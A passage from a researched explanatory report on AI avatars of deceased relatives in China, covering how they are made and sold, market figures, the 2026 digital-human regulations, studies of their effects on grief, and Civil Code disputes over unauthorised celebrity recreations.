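# AI avatars of deceased relatives and China's 2026 digital human regulation

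## How avatars of the dead are made and sold in China

An avatar of the dead is an AI-made likeness of a deceased person that speaks or holds conversations. Chinese companies sell these avatars to bereaved families, who may want a short video in which a grandfather gives his blessing or a figure on a tablet that answers them in a dead daughter's voice. Chinese media call the practice "AI resurrection". It exists in other countries too, but Cheng (2025) judges in *The law of digital afterlife*, a legal study of the Chinese trade, that it is most widespread and most commercial in China.

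Chinese regulators use the wider term "digital humans". In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules on these virtual figures, which have a human appearance and a voice, behaviour, interaction or personality. They may copy a real person or come entirely from an algorithm (Li, 2026, *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*). The term covers both a shopping-channel host who never existed and the avatar that Zhang Xinyu, a woman from Liaoning province, commissioned of her late father.

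### From photographs to conversation

To make an avatar, a company starts with whatever photographs, home videos and voice messages the family has kept. Cheng points out that relatives usually have this material, so the company seldom has to get into the dead person's accounts.

Companies have made very different claims about how much material they need. Walsh (2023) reported that some Chinese firms claimed to have made thousands of "digital people" from as little as 30 seconds of sound and video of the deceased. A lifelike figure traditionally took about two hours of filmed footage and a long period of training, according to China Daily's *iFlytek debuts digital human creator* (2026). The Chinese AI company iFlytek now generates one from a single still image, with facial expressions, gestures and lip movements that match the speech. iFlytek intends it for livestream sales, customer service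 and unstaffed shops. These businesses could still film an employee for two hours, so needing only one image matters more to bereaved families, who can no longer film their relative.

Software then animates the face by finding the mouth and eyes in the picture and generating frames in which they move in time with a soundtrack. Another program clones the voice by learning its pitch, timbre and rhythm from the recordings. It can then read any text aloud in something close to that voice. How close depends on the recordings and on when the clone was made. Walsh describes a couple in 2023 whose dead son, Xuanmo, was recreated as an avatar that spoke to them from the screen in a slightly robotic tone.

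An avatar needs words as well as a face and voice. In the simplest products, the customer writes a script. An avatar that converses needs a character, so the company also asks the relatives to fill in a detailed questionnaire or sit for an interview about the dead person's tastes, habits, temperament and memories. Old chat messages help too, since they show how the person wrote to the family.

A large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, produces the replies. In City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026), Zhang Zewei, founder of the Nanjing company Super Brain, describes the job as "training a personalized model on top of a large AI system". The general model supplies fluent Chinese and knowledge of the world, and training on the family's material makes it imitate one person. During a call, the system turns the living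 relative's speech into text, the model writes an answer in character, the cloned voice reads it out and the animated face mouths the words. Small details can make the imitation less convincing. 黄 (2026), in *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解*, describes a programmer whose model answered in one long block of text, unlike a person chatting, until he got it to add line breaks.

*用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意*, a September 2026 article about the business from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, distinguishes services that generate new answers from services that only search existing ones. HereAfter, a company of the second kind, had people record their stories while they were alive, and its AI picked the recording that best fitted a relative's question. Relatives heard the person's own words, but only on subjects the person had thought to record.

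An avatar that generates its replies can say things the dead person never said, which is both its appeal and the source of most disputes about it. It can talk about yesterday's weather or a grandchild born after the funeral. The parents of a girl who died at nine asked the company Super Brain to recreate her. According to City News Service, they can now enter imagined schooling, hobbies and milestones, which the system uses to generate a life she never had. The result is closer to a story her parents are writing with a machine, in her voice, than to a record of her.

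### What the customer pays

Cheng sorts the services into three tiers by cost and technical difficulty, with prices from around spring 2024. The cheapest is the talking photo, a still picture whose mouth and eyes move while it speaks or sings. The technology is mature and open-source, and sellers who made these clips in bulk charged as little as 10 yuan (about $1.40) each.

A customer could buy a call with a live operator for hundreds or thousands of yuan. The operator, an employee, talks spontaneously in front of a camera while software swaps in the dead person's face and voice. This needs no language model, and the quality of the imitation depends on how well the operator has learned the part. Cheng reports that many young people bought such calls for elderly relatives.

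The top product was a digital human that conversed by itself, using the method described above. The company hosted it on its own system, and the family logged in to talk to it by text or voice. Cheng puts the price at about 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, depending on how accurate and detailed a copy the family wanted.

Two years later, the lowest prices had hardly changed. City News Service searched Chinese e-commerce platforms in April 2026 and found listings from around 10 yuan, with shops charging about 20 yuan to animate a still image and roughly 100 yuan to add a cloned voice. At the top of the market, by contrast, Super Brain was charging between 1,000 and 10,000 yuan for avatars that respond in real time. It took about a month to make each one and included a tablet with some of the more expensive packages. Its most expensive avatar cost a fifth as much as the cheapest digital human that could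 converse in Cheng's range.

That comparison sets one company's price list against a range for a whole class of product, and other firms may well still charge more. But other evidence also suggests that prices have fallen. 钛媒体 cites a report by the American broadcaster NPR that a Chinese service of this kind cost $1,000 to $2,000 in 2023 and about $150 by May 2024. The drop is probably because firms can now rent the expensive parts, the talking figure and the conversational system, instead of building them. iFlytek says that large models are turning digital humans from a premium tool for big enterprises into a standard one for ordinary businesses. Each order still needs the family's own material and someone's time to work through it.

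### From funeral halls to phone apps

Individuals made copies of the dead before there was much of an industry. According to 钛媒体, the AI entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda gathered more than 8,000 lines of chat after her friend Roman died, and released a chatbot in his memory in 2016. The World of Chinese (2024) reports that the Taiwanese musician Tino Bao studied for a doctorate in AI technology after his daughter's death and set about making a copy of her that could chat with her parents.

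Funeral companies were the first businesses in China to see a market for avatars of the dead. According to Cheng, several of them began planning AI services from 2022. One was Fu Shou Yuan, among the country's biggest cemetery and funeral operators, which wanted to offer holographic projections of the dead, digital family trees and online memorial halls. Popular demand followed in 2023. The early products were short films assembled from a person's photographs. Later ones were digital figures that could speak to mourners at funerals.

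Cheng distinguishes the funeral company's avatar from those sold by the firms that followed. The funeral company's avatar was part of a farewell. It spoke its last words, and nobody expected it to outlast the burial or cremation. The later firms used much the same technology to sell families a continuing relationship with the dead, which often depended on a company's servers.

Tang Xiaoou, founder of the AI company SenseTime, died in December 2023. In March 2024, a digital avatar of him gave a talk on screen at the company's annual event. Observers remarked on how natural it looked compared with the stiff, badly synchronised digital humans of earlier years. Cheng tentatively dates the popularity of avatars of the dead from that talk. Within weeks, video makers were publishing unauthorised copies of dead celebrities, and demand for private avatars surged around the Qingming festival in April,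 when Chinese families sweep their ancestors' graves.

Super Brain is the best documented of the specialist firms that make avatars of the dead. Its founder, Zhang Zewei, traces the company to a friend whose father had died suddenly. To spare the dead man's elderly mother, the family used AI to simulate video calls from her son. Since 2023 the company has made avatars for more than 1,000 families. Some wanted an avatar of a dead brother or sister to reassure ageing parents, and others wanted a message from a dead relative for a wedding. City News Service reports that most families use the avatar only occasionally, on holidays, birthdays and anniversaries or when they suddenly miss the person. The company has also begun to make avatars of fallen soldiers for free. In AFP's *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'* (2026), Zhang says that Super Brain always obtains consent from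 family members of the deceased. He does not mention consent from the deceased, most of whom had died before the company became involved.

Customers can also use phone apps to make avatars themselves instead of ordering them from a firm. China Daily reported in April 2025 that Lingyu, an app that simulates humanlike conversation, had nearly 10,000 users two months after its launch that year, and that hundreds had signed up for its paid "Digital Life" service. Others used general chatbot apps not designed for mourning. Stuff's *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead* (2026) describes a woman called Roro who built a chatbot of her late mother on Xingye, a platform for AI characters.

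Users now have fewer ways to build these avatars themselves. According to Long Văn (2026), in *"Hồi sinh" người chết bằng AI*, an article on a Vietnamese business site, China's largest chatbot platforms began closing the features that let users build AI friends, lovers and dead relatives in July 2026. New rules on emotional AI took effect that month. If the account is right, the change affected general platforms first, while a company such as Super Brain, which deals with each family directly, had no such feature to close.

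### How large the trade is

Stories about avatars of the dead usually cite the state news agency Xinhua, which valued China's digital human industry at around 4.1 billion yuan ($600 million) in 2024, up 85 percent in a year. AFP repeated the figure in its report on Zhang Xinyu. *Market for AI 'digital humans' to skyrocket* (Cang, 2025) shows that it originated with the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and covers AI digital humans of every kind. Avatars of the dead are a small part of that market. A listing document that HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, published in 2026 puts customer service first among the main uses of digital humans, and on Chinese social media they mostly sell things.

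Even the total market size is uncertain. iiMedia Research's *2025年中国数字人产业发展报告* (2025) gives 33.92 billion yuan for the "core" digital human market in the same year, about eight times IDC's figure. The two firms are presumably counting different things, and neither figure is strong evidence in an argument about mourning.

There seems to be no measured figure for avatars of the dead alone, only a forecast. In 2024 The World of Chinese, citing the Chinese outlet The Paper, reported that reviving loved ones with AI was expected to be a trillion-yuan industry in the near future. That is very hard to believe, because a trillion yuan is more than 240 times what IDC counted for all AI digital humans in 2024. iiMedia projects a similar figure, about 1.05 trillion yuan in 2030, but it covers all the business that digital humans of every sort will stimulate across the economy.

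The trade appears to bring in little money. If each of Super Brain's first 1,000 families had paid the top price of April 2026, the company would have taken in 10 million yuan over about three years, or roughly 0.25% of IDC's total for 2024 alone. Earlier customers may have paid more, and Super Brain has many competitors. But Lingyu counted its paying users in the hundreds, and 钛媒体 notes that the founder of YOV, which calls itself a world leader in the field, spoke in 2026 of only several thousand users. The trade has still attracted wide public interest. A single video of a Super Brain avatar, released in April 2026, led to a hashtag with more than 90 million views on the social network Weibo.

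### The rules in play

Marina Zhang, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told AFP that China governs new digital technologies by the logic of "develop first, then regulate, and perfect in the process". Avatars of the dead fit the description only in part. Some of the law that bears on them is older than the trade, and China Daily (2025) pointed to two such laws, the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, as existing protection for the dead. Six texts matter for the cases that follow:

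- **Civil Code**, in force since 1 January 2021: Article 994 lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents bring a claim when someone harms that person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains.
- **Personal Information Protection Law**, in force since 1 November 2021: Article 49 lets close relatives consult, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data for their own lawful interests, unless the person arranged otherwise before death.
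- **Deep synthesis rules**, in force since 10 January 2023: anyone who uses AI to edit a person's face or voice needs that person's separate consent, meaning consent given specifically for that use.
- **Labelling rules**, in force since 1 September 2025: AI-generated content must carry a label.
- **Companion rules**, in force since 15 July 2026: these govern AI that keeps up an emotional relationship with a user.
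- **CAC draft** on digital humans, published on 3 April 2026: it would require consent before a person's data goes into a digital human and, as Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) reports, a prominent label on all digital human content.

The last entry is worded with "would" because a draft for comment is not binding. The regulator takes comments for about a month, makes any revisions it wants, and then issues a final version with an effective date. Companies cannot violate the rules or be punished under them before that date. The fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan that AFP lists for violations of the CAC draft are therefore only proposed.

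Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) gives the comment period for the companion rules as 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. The rules took effect less than six months after it closed. Wording can change between the draft and the final version, so a law firm's summary from the draft stage, such as Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), shows what the regulator proposed but is an unreliable guide to what a company must now do. The CAC took comments on its digital human draft until early May 2026. Until it issues a final version, a company that copies a dead person's face and voice must comply with the other five texts.

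## Zhang Xinyu's avatar of her father, and whether such avatars help the bereaved

Zhang Xinyu, a 47-year-old who lives in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, felt depressed and lonely after her father died of cancer. About two years before AFP reported her story in April 2026, she went to Super Brain, which made her an avatar that looks and sounds like him. She now talks with it online, and told AFP that doing so made her feel "fully recharged in an instant and filled with motivation once again".

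Some of Zhang's friends worried that she would become too immersed in a virtual world and "never be able to move on", and they called what she got from the avatar "false comfort". Zhang answered that "even if the comfort itself is simulated, the love behind it is real".

Zhang's friends raised two objections. They said the comfort is false because there is nobody on the other side of the screen to give it. Zhang more or less grants this, but replies that her feeling for her father doesn't depend on the software. They also predicted that she would get stuck in her grief. Her reply doesn't address this, since people get stuck in grief because they loved someone. Testing the prediction would require evidence of how people with avatars fare over months and years.

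AFP's account leaves out most of the details that would help in judging Zhang's case. It gives no price, though Walsh reported in December 2023 that Super Brain charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for a basic avatar, and Zhang probably ordered hers within months of that. It doesn't mention which photographs or recordings she provided, or whether her father had ever wanted an avatar. The most important omission is how often she uses it, because using it every night is quite different from using it only at New Year. AFP also doesn't describe how Zhang felt between conversations, or whether her depression lifted.

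The mother of Ruirui, a girl who died in 2021 at age nine, described a similar comfort to the state broadcaster CCTV. There is no reason to doubt either woman's account of how she felt, but journalists look for people with a story to tell. A mourner who tried an avatar once and found it creepy is much less likely to appear on television.

Super Brain's founder, Zhang Zewei, told City News Service that he had seen children recover from depression after interacting with avatars of their dead parents. He sells the avatars, and his claim comes without figures on how many children recovered or got worse.

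Some users talk to an avatar every day. For *Chinese companies offer to resurrect dead loved ones. It raises questions*, Feng (2024) interviewed Sun Kai, a technology executive whose mother died suddenly in 2018. Sun was working on computer models of human voices at the time, and he asked his company's chairman why they shouldn't model his mother too. He now turns to the avatar when work pressure builds up. "I don't see her as a digital avatar but as my real mother," he told Feng. Taken literally, this is what Zhang's friends fear. But Sun helped make the avatar and knows what it is, so he may only have been describing how the conversations feel.

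### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists broadly believed that mourners recover by letting go of the dead. In 1996, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued in *Continuing Bonds* that people commonly keep up a relationship with someone who has died, and that this can help them cope. Li and Lan (2026) start from this theory in *Remember You*, an interview study of Chinese users, and suggest that talking to an AI version of a dead person can be part of healthy mourning "within reasonable bounds".

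If the theory is right, Zhang doesn't have to stop talking to her father in order to recover. But the theory covers many kinds of bond. *Grief-related social media use and perceived social media support among bereaved students*, a 2026 study, used a 16-item questionnaire that separates internalised bonds, such as taking the dead person as a role model, from externalised ones. One item for externalised bonds is "I actually heard the voice of the deceased speak to me".

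An avatar supplies that second experience on demand. The questionnaire was presumably designed for mourners who hear a voice in an empty room, so a high score would mean something different for Zhang, who knows where the voice comes from. Continuing bonds theory gives good grounds for thinking that her wish to stay close to her father is ordinary, but much weaker grounds for thinking that a talking copy of him is a good way to do it.

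The friends' worry also has a clinical counterpart, called prolonged grief disorder. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intense and persistent yearning for the dead person that, along with other symptoms, interferes with daily life. Symptoms must last at least six months under the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, and at least a year in adults under the American Psychiatric Association's. Most bereaved people never develop the disorder. In research the paper cites, the rate is about 9.8% after a natural death and 49% after an unnatural or traumatic one, such as an accident or a suicide.

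AFP doesn't suggest that Zhang has the disorder. Her father died of an illness, and missing him badly two years later isn't enough for a diagnosis. But the gap between those two rates complicates research on avatars, because some of Super Brain's best-known commissions followed sudden deaths, including one in a car accident. If many of its customers had prolonged grief disorder, the avatars might have caused it, or people in the worst grief might be the most likely to buy one.

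### How an avatar might make grief worse

Huang (2026), in *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, argues that avatars foster dependence. The better an avatar copies someone's face, voice and character, the more easily it becomes a stand-in for that person. Talking to it offers an escape from pain and loneliness, so the mourner keeps going back and neglects relationships with the living. The loss then becomes harder to accept. Huang fears that the mourner may develop prolonged grief disorder, become less able to get on with other people, and in serious cases become anxious or depressed.

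Huang also worries that a company could exploit a customer's attachment by slipping advertisements into the conversation. It's harder to be sceptical of a product when an avatar of your mother recommends it, and the customer might buy things without noticing the sales pitch.

Each step of the dependence argument is plausible, but Huang reasons from other scholars' writing and has no data on users. The step from comfort to withdrawal most needs evidence. Someone could talk to a dead parent's avatar for ten minutes and then go out to dinner with friends. The argument requires the avatar to replace living company. Withdrawal might also come first and make a mourner more likely to want an avatar.

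The Shanghai newspaper 文汇报, in *“复活”逝者* (2024), reported research suggesting that avatars of the dead might interfere with how the brain deals with grief, and so leave people unable to move past their loss. Researchers would have to follow users over time to check this possibility too.

Many people share the worry without having tried an avatar. In October 2024, Lu and colleagues interviewed 25 adults in Guangdong province, 23 of whom had lost someone. All had degrees, and nine were doctors or nurses. One interviewee feared that an avatar might keep a mourner "trapped in the past". Another asked what the point was of bringing back someone who was gone. But the interviewees also thought avatars could let people say a goodbye they had missed, or help a child who barely remembered a dead parent. Their approval depended largely on who would use the avatar and how vulnerable that person was.

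The researchers recruited members of the public, not users, so the interviews record what people expect to happen. A survey of 129 people by Fu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning*, has the same limit. They studied whether the families of people who had died of cancer would accept such technologies, which is close to Zhang's situation, but they measured the intention to use them, not the effects of using them. About two thirds of the respondents were 25 or younger.

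### What users have told researchers

Li and Lan's study is the most useful for judging Zhang's case because they interviewed people in China who had been talking to an AI version of a dead person, by text or voice, for at least a month. They recruited 26 users through social media and interviewed each for between 40 minutes and an hour. Half had been having these conversations for six months or less, and two for two years, about as long as Zhang. Seven had lost a parent. None used a Super Brain avatar. Seventeen used Doubao, a general chatbot they had set up to play the dead person.

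Most said that it brought them relief, and for some this was partly because they found it hard to talk to friends about their grief. One woman had told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied that what was done was done and she had to move forward. Users were also afraid of wearing their friends out. They didn't have that worry with a chatbot, which was also available at three in the morning. Another woman felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the AI grandmother she felt forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. Zhang told her friends something similar.

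A third woman compared the chatbot to a crutch "that can support me for a moment". The comparison fits both sides of the debate, since people with a broken leg need crutches but are supposed to stop using them once it heals.

Li and Lan found that many users were already wary of depending on the chatbot. One man, who had recreated a dead friend, was afraid that he would come to treat it as his friend and get hurt again. The chatbot's mistakes also helped users keep their distance, because when it got a shared memory wrong, they remembered what they were talking to. If these mistakes do protect users, that protection will weaken as the technology improves and avatars make fewer of them.

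The interviews also turned up a problem that Zhang's friends hadn't mentioned. Someone with a full life, plenty of friends and no sign of prolonged grief can still lose track of what the dead person was like. One woman said she was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern her father had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. Another showed her AI grandmother an old photograph, and the chatbot replied with a story about a windy day when the woman, as a girl, had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

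*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled study at the University of Colorado Boulder. Sixteen bereaved people each had two text conversations of about 20 minutes. In one, the chatbot spoke as the dead person ("I miss you"). In the other, it talked about that person in the third person, like a family archivist. A researcher entered each message into the language model GPT-4, checked the answer and pasted it into the chat, which took 60 to 90 seconds per message. Participants knew the chatbot was a simulation and that an operator was present.

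The conversations affected people strongly, even though the set-up was slow and rather artificial. One woman said that the first-person version gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the chatbot for keeping the promise. The third-person version was meant to keep some distance, but several participants still addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa". They cared more about the chatbot's manner than its factual accuracy. A single greeting that his stepfather would never have used spoiled the conversation for one man.

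Not everyone wanted so much closeness. One woman preferred the third-person version because the other was "almost too real". Some people who liked the experience also distrusted it. A man who imagined using the chatbot for months said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become".

According to the University of Colorado Boulder, all the participants said they would use the technology again, but almost all feared what would happen if their grieving relatives used it. One woman thought her brother, who was still struggling with a death, could become addicted. Zhang likewise thinks she is fine, while her friends worry about her. People may exaggerate the danger to others because they see others' grief only from outside, or they may judge other people's risk more accurately than their own. Manning and colleagues suspect that general anxiety about AI explains much of the worry, but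 their interviews can't really establish which explanation is right.

People who lost their AI relatives after China's companion rules took effect in July 2026 provide better evidence of attachment. 澎湃新闻's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) describes Luo Mengmeng, whose AI grandfather was on a platform that was about to remove him. The day before the removal, she deliberately stayed away from him. Late that night she scrolled aimlessly through her phone, and compared herself to someone afraid of injections who looks around the room while waiting for the needle. The article describes what she and other users went through as a "second farewell".

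Luo was plainly attached to the AI grandfather. It is harder to say whether the attachment had been bad for her, because people are also distraught when they lose a box of family letters in a fire. But a bereaved person who takes comfort from an avatar risks a second loss, and a company or a regulator may decide when it happens.

### Who is missing from the studies

Some mourners in the two user studies felt comforted or forgiven, and at least one came away unsure of her own memories. Because everyone chose to take part, the interviews can't establish how common these reactions are. Li and Lan acknowledge that recruiting online may have brought them people who were already comfortable with new technology, which could explain why the interviewees were so positive. Their one-month minimum also excluded anyone who tried a chatbot for an evening and hated it.

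The bias could also run the other way. People who used an avatar for a few weeks, felt better and forgot about it may have had little reason to answer a recruitment notice. Someone who now spends every evening with an avatar of a dead husband may not have wanted to discuss it with a researcher. The sample could be missing both the best and the worst outcomes, and nobody knows in what proportion.

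It is also hard to tell from these studies how avatars affect people over time. Dependence takes months to develop, so a study in which people spent 40 minutes with two chatbots could show only that they feared it. Li and Lan's users had much longer experience, but the researchers interviewed them only once and had no measure of their grief from before they started. Grief usually eases with time, so if Zhang or anyone in the studies feels better two years after a death, they can't know whether they would have felt just as well, or better, without an avatar.

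HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) describes a review of 169 randomised trials of treatments for bereaved people. The reviewers concluded that individual psychotherapy can reduce symptoms of grief disorder and depression, though many of the trials had a substantial risk of bias. There seems to be no such trial of an avatar of the dead. On present evidence, therapy is a much better choice for someone with prolonged grief disorder.

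Researchers could test avatars in a trial. Researchers in a Chinese study registered on Tundra Space plan to divide 126 bereaved adolescents into three groups. One will do AI-assisted guided writing about grief, another will do a different kind of guided writing, and the third will write freely. The researchers will compare the severity of prolonged grief symptoms and expect to finish in May 2027. The AI in that trial doesn't play a dead relative, but the same design, with an avatar in one group and a photograph album in another, would test the friends' prediction far better than more interviews would. It would raise its own ethical problems, since some mourners would get an avatar that might harm them and might then have to give it up.

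### Photographs, letters and ancestor rites

One reply to the dependence argument is that mourners have always sought similar connections with the dead, and few people would say that keeping her husband's letters stops a widow from moving on. Undark (2024) points out that some bereaved people reread the dead person's emails or play their old voice messages, sometimes for years. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland* includes early results from interviews with 17 bereaved adults in the Chinese part of the project. Many of them kept up a connection through the dead person's belongings, and fear of forgetting the person was a common problem.

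Many Chinese families bring offerings to the graves at Qingming and speak to the dead, and families also honour their ancestors at the winter solstice. Avatars have fitted into these customs quite easily. Walsh described a father who played an AI-made version of his dead son's voice at the grave. In December 2023, the cemetery company Fu Shou Yuan launched a free "AI tribute", in which mourners at a memorial service watched a two- or three-minute scene from the dead person's life, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Funeral homes come up with 'digital human' to mourn the dead* (2023).

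China Daily's *Mourners rely on AI to reconnect with lost relatives during Qingming Festival* (2025) describes a man in Tianjin who asked the avatar of his grandfather, "How are you doing over there, Grandpa?" The avatar replied in a familiar voice that he was well and spent his time playing chess and chatting with old friends. A grandson might ask the same question at a graveside. Nothing in the exchange suggested that the old man was still alive, and it's hard to see how it would stop anyone from accepting his death.

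*From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice*, by the Tsinghua University philosopher Wang, places this reply in a long history. In early Confucian sacrifices, a living person, the personator, took the place of the dead ancestor. Later a tablet replaced the personator, and then a portrait replaced the tablet. Wang thinks avatars could be a third such change. A personator was arguably closer to an avatar than a photograph is, since a personator could respond to the family.

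The comparison with old customs has limits. A letter contains only what the dead person chose to write, and it never changes. A festival falls on a set date, and relatives usually go together and then go home. An avatar that generates its answers can invent details, such as a windy day and a scarf, and keep a conversation going at any hour for as long as the user wants. The comparison therefore works best when people use avatars as they use those customs, and it does little to defend a private conversation every night.

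Wang accepts much of this. Confucian mourning requires people to express their grief fully but also to restrain it, and emotional dependence on an avatar would upset that balance. Treating the avatar as a replacement for the dead person would also be disrespectful. Wang therefore wants to keep avatars within the rites of mourning and sacrifice, which have a time and place set apart from ordinary life. Huang argues for a similar limit for psychological reasons, and wants mourners to treat an avatar as a temporary aid, with counselling and mutual-help groups for those at risk of depending on it.

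Some businesses have tried to put limits on the conversation. China Daily reported in 2024 on a studio where a trained therapist guides what the avatar says in real time. A therapist could notice that a client was getting worse, which an app might not. But every conversation needs a professional, so the service is unlikely to replace a chatbot that people can open on their phones at night.

Most of Super Brain's customers may need no such supervision. If they use the avatar as rarely as City News Service reported, they already treat it much like a visit to a grave. Sun Kai talks to an avatar every day, so following him for five years would be more informative than following someone who logs in only at Qingming.

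## Dead celebrities recreated without their families' consent

In March 2024, some Chinese video makers recreated dead celebrities without asking their families and posted the results publicly, whereas Zhang Xinyu and Sun Kai each wanted an avatar of a parent for their own use. The video makers chose Coco Lee, a Hong Kong-born singer who had died in July 2023, Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer and actor who took his own life in 2016, and the actor Godfrey Gao.

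### The videos and the families' objections

The Lee video appeared on Weibo as a tribute. According to Conventus Law's *Who Knew Resurrecting The Dead Could Be So Much Trouble?*, it showed Lee thanking and encouraging her fans in her own voice. She had left no such message. A stranger chose the words and used generative AI to assemble the video from existing footage and recordings. Cheng puts the celebrity videos in the middle tier of the trade, alongside face-swapped calls. Fraudsters use the same technique to impersonate people.

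The recreated stars told fans that they had "never left", and one video maker called the work an "expression of love". A fan may find the claim that the stars "never left" sentimental and harmless, but Qiao's parents had lived with his death for more than seven years.

Qiao's father asked for the videos to be removed, and his request drew more than 240 million views on Weibo. In South China Morning Post's *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger’s digital version of late son*, he condemns people who recreate the dead without their grieving families' permission and calls for regulation. Gao's family also demanded removal, according to OECD's *Unauthorized AI 'Resurrection' of Deceased Celebrities Sparks Legal and Ethical Backlash* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Another entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Singer Li Wen Cause Harm* (2024), which uses Lee's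 Chinese name, records distress to her family and commercial use of the videos. AI writes the summaries in this database, so they are better evidence that the families objected than of the families' exact words.

Asia News Network's *AI ‘resurrection’ of dead stars raises ethical, legal concerns* (2024) reported that some internet users saw the videos as a memorial, while many of the families said they had brought further grief. It is unclear what became of the videos. Even if a maker deletes one, other users may have copied it, and the family then has to get each copy removed.

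Money was a motive as well as love for the stars. In *人工智能“复活”技术*, a study of the Chinese debate, Hong and Ruan (2025) describe sellers who advertised paid "resurrection" services in the comments under the celebrity videos. A clip of Qiao could thus serve as a demonstration for someone else's business. Other sellers offered avatars of the dead stars themselves on shopping sites.

By contrast, the musician Tino Bao recreated his own late daughter to comfort himself and his wife. In March 2024 her avatar sang a birthday song to her mother. Cheng mentions Bao when describing what many people saw as a good use of the technology. But his wishes were not hers, and she could not agree to the song after her death, just as Qiao could not agree to his video.

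### What the Civil Code already forbids

Lawyers condemned the celebrity videos under the existing Civil Code, without waiting for a law on AI. Several told Chen and Zheng (2024), in *Chinese Boom in AI-Generated Clips of Dead, Living Stars May Be Illegal*, that posting such videos and selling the avatars probably broke existing law. Zhao Jingwu, who teaches law at Beihang University, told the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报 (2024) that recreating a dead person without the close relatives' consent was a very typical infringement.

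Article 1019 of the Code forbids anyone to make, use or publicise a person's likeness without that person's consent, unless another law allows it. A likeness is any image by which people can identify someone, and the article expressly covers images falsified with information technology, so a convincing animation of a singer's face counts. A company that holds the rights in a recording of a star still needs the star's consent to publish the image. Article 1023 applies the same rules to voices, as far as they fit.

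Article 1019 also applies to uses that make no money. The older law forbade only the use of a likeness for profit, but the Civil Code dropped that condition. A free tribute therefore needs consent just as an advertisement does, even if its creator made it out of affection for the star.

Article 1020 lists the exceptions. People may do the following without consent, if they do it in a reasonable way:

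- use images that are already public, as far as necessary for personal study, art appreciation, classroom teaching or scientific research
- show a person's image where news reporting makes that unavoidable
- use an image as far as a state organ needs it to carry out its lawful duties
- show a person's image where that is unavoidable in depicting a public place
- use an image to protect the public interest or the person's own lawful interests.

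Cheng thinks a fan could use the first exception to make an avatar of a dead star for private enjoyment, without publishing it or making money from it. That seems right, but the exception wouldn't have protected the people who made the March 2024 videos, because they posted them publicly. It also seems unlikely that anyone's personal appreciation of Lee required a video in which she addressed all her fans.

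These articles are written for cases where the person pictured is alive to agree or refuse. Under the Code, people stop being subjects of civil law when they die. Article 994 lets relatives sue over harm to a dead person's likeness, reputation and other protected interests. The spouse, children and parents may each sue an outsider. Other close relatives, such as brothers and sisters, may sue only if the dead person left no spouse or children and both parents have died.

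Qiao's father could therefore have sued. A singer's sister could not sue while their mother was alive, and a fan or an old friend could never sue. As parents, Bao and his wife could have sued anyone else who made an avatar of their daughter.

Cheng reads these articles together and concludes that close relatives can give or refuse consent to the use of a dead person's likeness, though the Code doesn't say so outright. This inference is easy enough to make when a united family objects to a stranger's video, but much harder when relatives disagree.

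### A novel and a domain name

Chinese courts protected the dead long before AI could recreate them. "Lotus Girl" was the popular name of a well-known actress who died in 1944. In 1987 the Tianjin newspaper Tonight published a novel about her life from age 17 to 19, and the author had not asked anyone's permission. In the novel, she has romances with three men, and her mother accepts betrothal gifts and agrees to let her become a concubine. It also includes invented scenes in which gang leaders molest her. Her mother, who was still alive, sued the author and the newspaper.

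No statute clearly covered the case, so the Tianjin court asked China's Supreme People's Court for guidance, which replied that the law should protect a dead person's reputation and that the dead woman's mother had the right to sue. The Tianjin court then mediated a settlement. The newspaper had to publish the author's apology, its own apology and the mother's account of her daughter's life. Nobody could reprint the novel in its original form, and any later version needed the relatives' approval. The court left the parties to agree on compensation.

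Much like the video makers, the novelist attached invented conduct to a real name. But the novel made the actress and her mother look bad. A video in which Coco Lee thanks her fans does not make her look bad, so a claim about reputation would be weak.

A dispute over the writer Lu Xun's name is closer to the celebrity videos. In early 2008 his son discovered that someone had registered domain names consisting of Lu Xun's name and was offering them for sale. The son asked a court to order the seller to stop using the domain names, hand them over and pay damages. The court held that he was entitled to protect his father's name and that the seller had infringed it by using it commercially, although the domain names did not insult Lu Xun.

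The court also relied on Lu Xun's standing in Chinese history, and found that the seller had violated the public interest and social ethics. The family of a lesser-known pop singer might not do as well. Both cases predate the Civil Code, although its Article 994 now explicitly covers reputation and name.

Chinese law sets no fixed number of years for such claims, and close relatives can bring them as long as any of those relatives are alive. California protects a person's name and likeness against commercial use for 70 years after death, and New York for 40. Lu Xun died in 1936, so by 2008 his son would have been too late under either term.

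### The family or the dead

Suppose a company advertises tea with a flattering avatar of a long-dead film star, and viewers like it. The star's daughter, her only surviving relative, isn't distressed, but she never agreed to the advertisement and wants the company to stop or pay her. Her chances depend on whom Article 994 protects, which Chinese scholars disagree about.

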